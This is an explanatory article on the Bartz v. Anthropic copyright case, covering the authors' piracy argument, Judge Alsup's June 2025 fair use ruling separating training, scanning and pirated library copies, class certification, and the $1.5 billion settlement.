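# Justin Nelson's copyright case against Anthropic and Judge Alsup's June 2025 fair use ruling

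## What was the case about, and what did Nelson's team argue about piracy?

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three book authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude. Claude runs on large language models, programs that learn statistical relationships between fragments of text from a huge body of writing and use them to produce new text. The authors alleged that Anthropic had copied their books without permission, both when it downloaded them from pirate libraries (websites and file collections that offer unauthorised copies) and when it trained its models on them. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on the training and against it on the pirated books. The company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

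The ruling treated how a company gets a book separately from how it uses it, a distinction the authors' lawyers, Justin Nelson and two colleagues, had made months earlier. They had argued that a company could be liable for downloading a book even if a court approved of everything it did afterwards.

### The authors and their lawyers

Andrea Bartz sued over four novels, including *We Were Never Here*. Charles Graeber wrote *The Good Nurse* and a book on cancer immunotherapy. Kirk Wallace Johnson wrote three works of non-fiction, including *The Feather Thief*, about a natural history heist. They filed a proposed class action on 19 August 2024, according to the Daily Journal's *Authors v Anthropic* (2025). This meant they sued for themselves and, if the judge later gave permission (called class certification), for every other copyright holder in the same position. Two companies that Bartz and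 Johnson had set up to market their work joined the suit that December.

Nelson, a partner at the law firm Susman Godfrey, was co-lead counsel with Rachel Geman of Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein. Rohit Nath, also of Susman Godfrey, led for the authors at summary judgment and presented the piracy argument to Alsup in person. Nelson's most visible courtroom role before that was at a January 2025 tutorial where both sides explained to the judge how language models work.

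The suit grew out of an earlier one, in which the two firms were already representing John Grisham, George R.R. Martin, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Geman recalled in an interview with Todd for *Litigators of the Week* (2025) that many more writers then contacted them, wanting to hold other AI companies to account. Nelson said that in mid-2024 a news story revealed that Anthropic had used a pirated dataset called Books3, which gave the firms a case against the company.

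Bartz, Graeber and Johnson described the history of Books3 in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Shawn Presser, an independent developer, announced the dataset in October 2020 and described it as everything on Bibliotik, a pirate site. Books3 then became part of The Pile, a public collection of more than 800 gigabytes of training text hosted by the nonprofit EleutherAI. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Proof News that the company had used The Pile for Claude. The plaintiffs also cited a December 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers described a dataset drawn mostly from The Pile and containing "32% internet books".

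### What Anthropic had collected

The complaint alleged the theft of hundreds of thousands of books. The evidence ran to millions. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup counted more than seven million pirated copies, from three downloads:

- In January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, with its 196,640 books.
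- In June 2021 Mann downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, which another federal court had ordered to shut down in 2015.
- In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi.

Alsup wrote that Mann, and later the company, knew these books were pirated. Anthropic's engineers knew that LibGen and PiLiMi shared many titles. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup recounted that the engineers checked the company's existing holdings with this overlap in mind about a month before the 2022 download.

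Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Over time the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but did not pursue the conversations, and turned to distributors and retailers for print copies. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away.

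Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in a permanent internal store, the central library. For each model, engineers picked sets of books from the library and made further copies, called training copies. They cleaned these and converted them into the number sequences that a model can process. Anthropic also kept the books that nobody picked, because it planned to "store everything forever". The pirated collections included six of the three authors' nine titles, and the scanned books included all nine. Anthropic held five pirated copies of *The Good Nurse*.

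These facts mostly follow the authors' account. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to accept the authors' version wherever the evidence allowed it.

### Fair use and summary judgment

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to make copies of a work. Fair use, in Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, is a defence that permits some copying without a licence. A judge weighs four factors:

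1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one whose purpose or character differs from that of the original work, weighs in favour of fair use.
2. The nature of the original work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. How much of the work the copier took, measured against what the purpose reasonably required.
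4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Judges have no formula for adding up the fair use factors. Each factor describes a "use", so a judge must first decide how many uses there were, and most of the fight over piracy was about that question. If downloading, storing and training were parts of a single use, a strong argument for training could justify the downloads too. If the downloads were a separate use, Anthropic had to justify them on their own.

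Anthropic asked early for summary judgment on fair use alone, before Alsup had ruled on class certification. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge gives when the undisputed facts, read in favour of the side opposing the request, decide the question. Because fair use is a defence, Anthropic had the burden of proving it, and any gaps in the evidence would count against it. Anthropic had resisted giving a full account of which library copies it had used for what, and Alsup held those gaps against it.

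### The acquisition claim

Nelson, Nath and J. Craig Smyser, another Susman Godfrey lawyer on the case, set out the argument in *Poisoning the WeLL(M)*, in the Winter 2024 issue of *The Advocate*, a state bar journal for litigators. On acquisition, they argue that downloading a book from a pirate library is itself infringement, whatever the downloader later does with the copy.

They begin with a 16-year-old in 2000 who uses Napster, the file-sharing service, to get an 'N Sync album for free. The teenager wants to enjoy the music and find inspiration for a garage boy band, a creative purpose roughly like the one AI companies claim for themselves. In 2001 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind courts in California, held Napster liable for enabling its users' infringement. That ruling required that people who downloaded songs to play at home were infringers.

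The next example is an artist who buys a song, remixes it and sells the result. The song's owner can sue over both the remixing and the sales, and a court will apply the four fair use factors to each. Nelson and colleagues compare this to *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court's 1994 decision about a musical parody. If the artist pirated the song instead of buying it, they argue, the analysis of the remix and the sales stays the same, but the owner can also sue over the download, and the artist can't answer that claim by showing that the remix was fair. In their words, acquisition is "not a 'use' amenable to a fair use defense".

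Nelson's team cited the music industry's lawsuits against individual file-sharers as authority. Most of those settled, but two went to trial, against Joel Tenenbaum and Jammie Thomas-Rasset. The record labels won both, and appeals courts upheld the judgments in 2011 and 2012. Nelson and colleagues present these rulings as the unanimous view of the federal courts, which is a stronger reading than the two cases support. As the lawyers themselves note, the appeals courts had no fair use issue before them, and neither defendant was making a new work out of the songs. The judgments show that someone who downloads pirated music to listen to it is liable. The appeals didn't test whether a later transformative purpose makes a difference, which is the point the AI companies dispute.

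The argument is also somewhat inconsistent. If acquisition is not a use, the four fair use factors don't apply to it. Yet the article adds that an AI company's commercial purpose weighs further against fair use, which is an argument under the first factor. The lawyers seem to have wanted a fallback argument that the company would lose even if the four factors did apply to the download.

The article also sorts training data by legal risk. Works in the public domain, such as *Dracula*, pose none. Text scraped from the open web is riskier, since a company that scrapes carelessly will collect pirated material as "bycatch". Collections that a company knows to be pirated, such as Books3, are the worst case, and the three lawyers see no defence for using them.

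They wrote that they also considered training on copyrighted books unfair, but that it would be a mistake to think the lawsuits depended on that alone. The piracy argument has a clear attraction for a litigator, because a judge can decide whether someone downloaded a pirated book without deciding whether a computer program really learns.

Much of the language was already in the lawsuit. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs had accused Anthropic of doing "what any teenager could tell you is illegal", called its source a "modern-day Napster" and complained that it had taken books "without even paying for an initial copy". In the complaint, these lines appear alongside arguments about training and lost licence fees, whereas the article treated the download as a separate claim that could survive on its own.

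### Five hypothetical cases

Anthropic wanted none of this in the case. Anthropic (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, treated the dispute as one about training only and argued that accusations of piracy had no place in a fair use analysis. Alsup was evidently less sure. On 3 April 2025 Alsup, in *Questions for Briefing* (2025), told both sides to explain how far each of five imaginary cases would violate copyright law:

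- **Case 1.** A reader buys an e-book at full price and reads it over five days, reloading the whole book each day.
- **Case 2.** The reader pays one cent for it instead, to a notorious counterfeiter called Books 'R' Cheap.
- **Case 3.** The one-cent buyer intends all along to write a transformative parody, and does.
- **Case 4.** The buyer has co-writers, and copies the counterfeit e-book for each of them.
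- **Case 5.** Someone buys the e-book at full price and gives it to a writer, who uses it for a transformative parody.

He added a variant: does it matter if the purchaser buys the book in print and converts it to a digital file straight away?

According to *Judge Alsup ask parties to address 5 hypothetical cases* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the questions test whether a pirated source affects the fair use analysis. That seems right, and the cases also match Anthropic's conduct fairly closely. Case 3 repeats the remix artist case with a parody instead of a remix. Case 4 adds the further copying needed for a group project, much as Anthropic made training copies from files it already held. The variant corresponds to Anthropic's scanning operation.

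The authors answered the five cases in the brief they filed that month opposing Anthropic's motion. Under the reasoning of the *Advocate* article, Case 3 is easy because the buyer infringes by copying the counterfeit, however good the parody is. Case 5 is the lawful way to write the same parody.

The acquisition claim changed slightly in that brief. The article had denied that acquisition was a use at all. The authors now argued that downloading pirated books was a separate use, which could not be fair and which the court had to examine apart from training, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use*. Anthropic counted training as the only use, but the authors now counted at least two: building a vast central library and training particular models on selections from it. They said Anthropic should have paid for the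 pirated library copies. They also challenged the scanning, as an infringing change of format, and the training itself.

The new version was easier for Judge Alsup to accept because he could apply the ordinary four-factor test and would not have to announce a category of copying that fair use can never cover. Nath told Todd that the key was to frame the piracy as a separate violation by Anthropic, complete "the moment it copied bootleg books from pirate websites".

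### The hearing of 22 May 2025

During a 90-minute hearing, Alsup said he was inclined to find that Anthropic had violated the Copyright Act with its initial copies but that "the subsequent uses were fair use", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). He warned that he sometimes says such things and changes his mind.

Piracy bothered Alsup most. When Joseph Farris, for Anthropic, argued that the Supreme Court doubts whether bad faith matters to fair use, Alsup replied that he had a hard time seeing how someone could "commit what is ordinarily a crime" and be exonerated by a later transformative use. He raised the possibility that Anthropic might have to pay for the initial copies, perhaps at Amazon prices, and remarked that he had found books for a dollar at library sales. That remark was awkward for the authors, because damages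 based on used-book prices would be small even across several million books.

Nath compared Anthropic to the teenagers of the early 2000s who downloaded films and music for free over file-sharing networks, and later said the comparison had made the difference. He also tried to connect the downloads to market harm, citing a post in which one pirate library claimed that such libraries had been dying until AI developers came looking for training material. Farris called this a "hail mary" because Anthropic had paid the pirate libraries nothing and so could hardly be keeping them alive. Nath's market dilution argument, that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works even if it copies none of them, also failed. Alsup observed that mystery novels already have a good deal in common.

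Anthropic's lawyer conceded to Alsup that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Anthropic also accepted that a fair purpose would not excuse someone who kept pirated copies for other uses. But it had a central library that it meant to keep forever, which gave the authors most of what they needed to argue that Anthropic had done this itself.

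Alsup ended by asking both sides about *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 appeals decision that allowed Google to scan library books for a search tool. Anthropic had relied on the case, and he wanted to know whether that court had expressly approved the original copying and whether the parties there had briefed the point. Both sides filed answers the next day, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties file briefs on Google Books initial copying* (2025) reported. In its supplemental brief, Anthropic (2025) answered yes to both questions and pointed out that the Authors Guild had lost after making much the same argument about initial copies. The precedent is a serious obstacle to the claim that courts must always judge the first copy on its own. It is less useful for defending Anthropic's downloads from LibGen, because Google scanned books that university libraries already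 held.

### What the authors left out

The authors never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of their books, as the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), also notes. They argued that the models had memorised their works, and Alsup accepted this as true for the purposes of the motion, but Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public. The authors therefore had to argue that training was unlawful even if users never saw the copied text. They also had to rest much of their case for market harm on dilution and lost licence fees, which are harder to prove than infringing output.

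Bartz, Graeber and Johnson also did not move for summary judgment themselves. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a parallel suit in the same district, did so on the downloading of pirated books. Not moving gave Bartz, Graeber and Johnson an advantage, because Alsup had to read the evidence in their favor when deciding Anthropic's motion. On a motion of their own, he would have had to read it in Anthropic's favor. But it also meant they were not asking him to hold Anthropic liable for the pirated books, only to deny Anthropic's request and send the claim to trial.

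## What did Judge Alsup decide, and why?

In a 32-page order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training and scanning. On the pirated books, he denied Anthropic's request for summary judgment and set a trial, as the authors had asked. The results differ, often for copies of the same book, because he judged each use of a copy separately.

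### One use or several?

Alsup took this method from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court wrote that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. The case concerned a photograph that Warhol had used for a magazine illustration and 15 other works, one of which his foundation later licensed to a magazine.

Alsup therefore applied the four factors to each use separately. A use depends on what the copier did with the work, regardless of what the copier intended. For example, Google's image search used thumbnails only to point people to the full-size pictures. The copies from Google's book-scanning project had several uses, including a search tool, access for readers with print disabilities and backups in case the paper books were lost.

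The two sides argued most over *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a case from the 1990s. Texaco paid for the scientific journals in its central library. Its researchers infringed by photocopying articles for their own offices, though their occasional use of a copy in the laboratory might have been fair.

Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models and also built a library, and he treated the library's bought and pirated books separately.

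| Factor | Training copies | Bought and scanned library copies | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| 3. Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| 4. Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
| Outcome | Fair use; summary judgment for Anthropic | Fair use for a different reason; summary judgment for Anthropic | Summary judgment denied; trial set |

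Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen the books for the quality of their writing. He counted the second factor against fair use for all the copies, but it did not change the outcome.

### Training

Alsup found the training use transformative, "spectacularly so". People buy books to read them, whereas Anthropic used them to map statistical relationships between text fragments so that a model could write something new. The authors raised several objections, and Alsup accepted most of the underlying facts but rejected the objections on the law.

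The authors compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid the training. The comparison worked against them, because Alsup answered that authors can't stop anyone from learning from their books. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but he called it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

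The authors also argued that the law should not let computers do what people do. They relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a February 2025 ruling against a company that had trained an AI tool for legal research. Alsup pointed out that Ross's tool found court opinions, just like the product it competed with, and that the judge in that case had stressed twice that the tool wrote nothing new.

The authors also objected that the models had memorised the books' creative elements, not just elements that anyone may copy. One of their exhibits described the models as having memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Alsup assumed the memorisation had happened but gave weight to Anthropic's filters, which he compared to Google's limits on how many snippets of a scanned book anyone could see. He added that someone who memorised the modern classics and imitated a blend of their best writing would not break the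 law. If Claude ever gave users infringing text, the authors could bring a new case.

Alsup thought the plaintiffs had a stronger point about necessity, which matters under the third factor. Anthropic copied whole books, and it could have trained on other books or on none if it had spent more on, for example, staff writers to produce good examples and energy for extra rounds of training. But a copier only has to show that the copying was reasonably necessary. Both sides agreed that a model needs billions of words. Anthropic would have needed millions of books per model if it trained on books alone, and hundreds of thousands even if books were a small part of the mix. Alsup reasoned that at that scale, using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other.

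On the fourth factor, market effect, the authors argued that language models would dilute the market for their books with an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed those works would appear, but he compared the authors' objection to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original writing and doesn't protect authors from competition.

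The authors also claimed lost licence fees. Anthropic had called this claim circular because the authors assumed that it would owe a fee for a use that might be fair. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. This is hardly a separate reason, since it follows from his view that authors have no right to control training.

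The ruling on training did not depend on where the books came from, though many summaries suggest it did. Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses To Certify Fair Use Decision For Early Appellate Review* (2025), for instance, describes the fair use ruling as covering "lawfully acquired and digitized books". Alsup set no such limit. He recounted that Anthropic had trained models on parts of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi as well as on scanned books, and then ruled that "the training use was a fair use". A training copy could therefore be fair use even if the pirated library file it was made from was infringing.

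### Scanning

Anthropic had paid for the print books, so the authors objected only to the change of format. The company argued that scanning was necessary for training. Alsup rejected that argument but approved the scanning on the narrower ground that each digital copy had replaced a print one.

Anthropic was entitled to keep the paper books it bought. It destroyed each one after scanning it, so it had no more copies than it had bought, and the digital copies took up less space and were easier to search. There was no evidence that it had shared or sold them outside the company. Alsup found this more clearly transformative than two earlier kinds of copying, both of which increased the number of copies. The trial judge in *Texaco* had suggested that copying a journal article onto microfilm to save space might be fair, and in 1984 the Supreme Court let people record television programmes to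 watch later.

Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than it paid for used paperbacks, but he reasoned that copyright owners have no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors seemed to argue that digital files are easier to pass on. Alsup saw no sign that Anthropic meant to distribute the files or could not keep them secure, and he said the authors could sue over any further copies.

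Because this reasoning depends on the scans replacing the paper books, it would not obviously protect a company that also kept the paper books or gave the scans to others. It also doesn't depend on AI, and would apply even if Anthropic had kept the scans as a searchable library and never trained a model on them.

### The pirated library

Anthropic had no right to hold the pirated books in any format. Alsup found that it had acquired them to build a library for "any number of further uses". Training was only one of those uses, since Anthropic kept even books it had decided not to train on. He wrote that almost any unauthorised copying would have been too much for such an open-ended purpose. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought.

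Anthropic accepted, for this motion only, that it had acted in bad faith, but argued that this could not decide the fair use question. Alsup agreed and did not rely on it. He still rejected the defence because Anthropic had built a library from pirated copies instead of paid ones. Bad faith would matter later if a jury had to decide whether the infringement was wilful.

Anthropic's main defence was that a highly transformative final use justifies each copy made along the way. Alsup thought this contradicted Anthropic's earlier argument that a copier's bad motives don't count, because the defence relied on Anthropic's good motives. If only conduct matters, intending to train models on a stored book some day does not make it a training copy.

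Anthropic then tried to distinguish *Texaco* by arguing that the disputed photocopies in that case had stayed in researchers' offices, whereas Anthropic had used its copies in the "laboratory", to train models. Alsup called this "a fast glide over thin ice". He pointed out that Anthropic also had copies it never used for training, that it kept them after the training was over, and that Texaco had at least paid for its library.

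Anthropic's best precedent was probably *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision. Accolade had copied Sega's game cartridges to work out how to make its own games compatible, and the court found fair use. Anthropic said the court had looked only at this final purpose. Alsup reasoned that Accolade had bought the cartridges first and then copied them solely to learn what compatibility required, so the court had only one purpose to judge. The Ninth Circuit had also reaffirmed that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe even if the end product does not. Alsup accepted that courts should be generous about the extra copies a fair use needs along the way, but he did not count the first copy of a book among them.

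He distinguished the Google cases in a similar way, because Google had started from authorised library copies. Google and the universities had also taken extensive measures to protect the scans, whereas Anthropic's library had no internal controls on access.

Finally, Anthropic argued that the authors had not necessarily lost a sale, because it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand. Alsup replied that it had done neither at the time. Buying a copy later would not cancel liability for the pirated one, though it might affect the amount of statutory damages.

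Alsup did not decide whether copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training were fair use. Hundreds of engineers could make such copies, and Anthropic had provided too little evidence about what the engineers did.

### How far the piracy ruling went

Alsup wrote that fair use did not justify the pirated library copies and that every factor pointed against Anthropic. He reached that conclusion by accepting the authors' version of the facts, which Anthropic could contest at trial. He did not enter judgment for the authors, though people often describe this part of the ruling that way.

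Alsup caused some of the confusion himself when he wrote in his class certification order that July that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies". When Anthropic complained, he replied in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (N.D. Cal. 2025) that the company would have "every opportunity to perfect its affirmative defense at trial". A jury would find the facts, and he would then decide whether the use was fair.

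Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated book that was available to buy. In the order's most quoted line on piracy, he called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately puts the book to a transformative use and then deletes it. That is very close to the acquisition claim Nelson's team had made, but it is not the order's holding. Alsup wrote that he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had not used the copies only for training, and he based his decision on the permanent library instead.

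The difference would matter to a company that downloaded pirated books, trained a model on all of them and deleted the files. The company would lose under the remark, but it would have a much better argument under the holding because it would not have built a library.

### Who raised the library theory?

Alsup credited the authors with arguing that building the library and training were two uses. In a motion filed on 14 July, Anthropic (2025) objected that they had never argued this and that the holding came from the judge himself. It quoted their brief as calling the downloads "a standalone act of infringement" but describing the use of the books as "using books to train LLMs".

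Edward Lee, a law professor who writes the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, agrees with Anthropic on this point. Lee thinks Alsup did not entirely adopt the argument from Nelson's firm and added the idea of a permanent library himself.

Alsup denied it in his August order. He pointed out that both sides had cited cases about whether someone had copied works to build a library. Anthropic had told third parties that it was building a "research library", and its opening brief had described collecting books as a step before training.

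Most likely, the authors argued for treating the downloads separately and supplied evidence that Anthropic had kept the books, and Alsup made the permanent library the centre of the case. The citations in the June order do not settle this. Alsup cited no page of the authors' brief for the sentence about two uses, and the pages he cited next, 15 and 25, concern their complaint about scanning. For his later finding that building the library was a use of its own, he cited pages 4 to 10 and a footnote on page 12, along with the hearing transcript and an internal Anthropic document.

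Anthropic's later conduct was irrelevant under the authors' theory but crucial under Alsup's, so Anthropic could try to win at trial by proving that it had kept the books only to develop models.

Anthropic had some evidence for that. Alsup had relied on testimony from Turvey, the head of the book-buying project, who joined well after the downloads and was talking about purchased books. Turvey had said yes when asked whether building a research library was "one and the same" as training models. Anthropic also said that Alsup had misread an internal document, and that "general purpose" in it described a model, not a library. These are fair criticisms of how Alsup used the evidence, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept books it had decided not to train on, or why it would not say which ones it had used.

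In its reply brief of 4 August, Anthropic (2025) gave a partial explanation for keeping the LibGen books, saying that it used them to run a filter that helps stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. This is a sensible reason to keep them, but filtering is a use other than training. By then Anthropic was describing its single purpose more broadly, as developing language models.

### The request for an early appeal

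Parties normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal. Anthropic asked Alsup to make an exception, which the law allows for a controlling legal question on which judges could reasonably disagree, if an immediate appeal might bring the case to an end sooner. It wanted the Ninth Circuit to answer two questions:

- Should a court judge fair use by the copier's ultimate purpose, or divide the copying into steps and judge each one?
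- Does getting a work from an unauthorised source weigh strongly against fair use, even if the ultimate use is transformative?

Anthropic's best evidence that judges disagreed was *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on similar downloads two days after Alsup's order. Anthropic also argued that Alsup's emphasis on whether a copier used and deleted books immediately was impractical, because developers need time to assemble and process training data, and they keep the raw files to reprocess them as techniques improve. A company that deleted everything at once might also be accused of destroying evidence.

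Anthropic wanted Alsup to reconsider the ruling if he refused the appeal, because it had never had a chance to answer the library theory and he had not been able to take *Kadrey* into account. According to Anthropic's account of their brief, the authors replied that his conclusions depended on the facts of the case and so were unsuitable for an early appeal.

On 11 August Alsup refused to pause the case. He wrote that the dispute over the pirated books "should be adjudicated only after a trial", when the Ninth Circuit would have a full record. Anthropic had still "refused to come clean" about which pirated books it had trained on, he wrote, and it might never have used most of them. He thought the company was asking for a rule that would let it pirate any number of books and keep them indefinitely, as long as it trained a model on some of them.

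Formally, this order denied only the pause. Daily Journal's *Judge denies stay in major AI copyright case, denies rush to trial* (2025) reported that Alsup had also refused to allow an early appeal, and Merchant & Gould dated that refusal to 12 August. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Halt Authors' Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* reported only that he appeared unlikely to allow one. The trial date remained 1 December.

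## How did the authors' lawyers use the piracy finding?

On their own, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages from the piracy finding, because Anthropic had pirated six of their books and the maximum is $150,000 per infringed work. To expose the company to large damages, their lawyers needed Alsup to let them sue on behalf of the owners of the other books it had downloaded.

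### Which books made it into the class?

The authors' lawyers had asked for class certification in March 2025, on the same day Anthropic asked for summary judgment. They proposed one class for scanned books and another for pirated books, which could cover either Books3 or LibGen and PiLiMi. On 17 July, Alsup certified only the LibGen and PiLiMi class.

These two collections came with good records. While the LibGen files were downloading, Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann also downloaded LibGen's catalogue, which listed each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN. It also listed each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that anyone could use to check whether a file was the one listed. Anthropic objected that the catalogue was unreliable and that matching millions of files to their owners would be unmanageable. But its expert could identify only ten files out of five million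 that contained no book, and Alsup put the likely error rate below one percent.

Alsup left Books3, the dataset that had prompted the lawsuit, out of the class because its records were patchier and its files less complete, and he thought it would be too hard to identify the titles and authors. According to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), Anthropic revealed its use of LibGen and PiLiMi only just before the March motions. Without that disclosure, the lawyers might have had no class. Alsup also rejected the scanned-books class, which had little left to claim after he ruled the scanning fair use.

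The class covered books with an ISBN or an Amazon identification number that someone had registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. Authors whose publishers had never registered their books received nothing. These conditions and the overlap between the collections reduced about seven million files to a final list of 482,460 works. Because of the registration requirements, every class member could claim statutory damages without proving lost sales for each book.

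Alsup included publishers as well as authors in the class, because either may own a stake in the right to copy a book. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* cites the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit, which observed that nobody had asked for this exact definition.

### What was the piracy worth?

A court awards statutory damages once per work, however many times the defendant copied it. An owner whose book was in both LibGen and PiLiMi could recover only once, and winning on training as well would not have added a second award. This limited how much the training ruling reduced the class's potential damages, though a win could have brought in books that Anthropic had only scanned or made a jury more generous.

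| Amount per work | Where the figure comes from | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | About $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic had reason to worry about a finding of wilfulness, even though no one expected a jury to award $72 billion. PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library, a pirate library that the FBI had shut down. When Mann saw that it was ready to download, he told colleagues "just in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved".

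Anthropic could not easily have paid even the $14.5 billion. By early September 2025, it had just raised $13 billion from investors and expected at least $5 billion in revenue over the next year, according to Fortune (2025).

### How did the two sides reach a deal?

Alsup had allowed settlement talks on 23 May 2025, the day after the fair use hearing. Several sessions with a mediator failed. Over the next two months he ruled on fair use and certified the class. On 31 July Anthropic petitioned the Ninth Circuit to review the certification immediately. When Alsup refused to pause the case, Anthropic also filed an emergency motion there.

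Meanwhile both sides were preparing for the December trial. They had taken 20 depositions, including those of the people who downloaded the pirate libraries, and expert reports were due on 29 August. Talks resumed that month under Layn Phillips, a former federal judge. On 25 August the authors' lawyers filed their opposition to the emergency motion, and both sides signed a binding term sheet the same day. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on the petition.

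The failed talks came before both rulings, so it's unclear from the dates which one changed Anthropic's mind. Certification seems to have mattered most, because it raised the company's maximum liability from under a million dollars to tens of billions. But the class had a claim worth that much only because Alsup had refused to excuse the pirated copies.

The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit could have reversed the class certification, and Anthropic could still have won on fair use at trial or on appeal. When Todd asked why $3,000 was the right figure, Nelson said the possible outcomes ran from zero to $150,000 per work, "and, even then, only if Anthropic could pay on all of that". He also pointed out that the settlement paid four times the $750 minimum, which a 2023 study had found to be the most common award.

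The risk of getting nothing was real, and it is the stronger part of Nelson's defence. The comparison with $750 is too flattering, because knowingly downloading millions of books is not a typical infringement. In the two file-sharing cases that Nelson's team had cited as authority, the awards were $22,500 per song against Joel Tenenbaum and $9,250 per song against Jammie Thomas-Rasset. But those cases involved a few dozen songs. Even at $9,250 per book, the award for this class would have been about $4.5 billion, and Anthropic would certainly have appealed.

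### What did each side give up?

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and a further $3,000 for each work beyond 500,000 on the list. None of the money could go back to the company. Anthropic did not admit wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Bloomsbury among publishers in line for payout from Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement* noted.

The company must also destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. That deadline moves if a court order or another legal duty requires the company to preserve the files, which seems quite likely while other authors are suing over them.

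In return, the owners gave up their claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. Alsup described the release as covering past inputs "up to the point of any AI output", which includes past training on these books. The owners kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the deal does not license future training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, wrote that the deal "pays for the piracy, not for the training itself". That is right about what gave the authors their leverage, but it leaves out the release of claims over past training.

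Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The statement does not cover Books3. Alsup had written in June that the company trained models on parts of both LibGen and PiLiMi. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic never released those models commercially. In the certification order, he added that models suffered a "performance hit" once Anthropic stopped training on pirated books, and that it looked for books to buy partly to recover from this.

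### Why did Alsup hesitate?

At a hearing on 8 September 2025 Alsup declined to approve the deal straight away. He wanted to know how the lawyers would find and notify the owners and divide the money. He sent 34 questions, and the answers ran to 53 pages. On 25 September he gave preliminary approval, calling the deal "a very good settlement for what was done here".

The lawyers' plan gave each work the same amount. For most books, the author and publisher would split it evenly by default, which the lawyers said matched the usual contract, but claimants could propose a different split. For educational books, where contracts vary more, claimants had to state their own shares. If the rights had reverted to the author, the publisher got nothing.

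Many authors resented sharing the settlement money with publishers. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), published by Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, called publishers the big winners and estimated that Bloomsbury alone stood to receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles.

### How did Judge Martínez-Olguín answer the objections?

Araceli Martínez-Olguín, another judge in the same federal district, took over the case after Alsup retired, and she gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (N.D. Cal. 2026), she considered 54 objections and comments and overruled every objection.

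She told those who thought $3,000 was too little that success at trial was not assured and that a loss would have left the class with nothing. Some objectors said the notices had missed people or steered them towards filing a claim. She found that the notices had reached potential owners of 99.5% of the listed works and had included the $150,000 maximum for damages.

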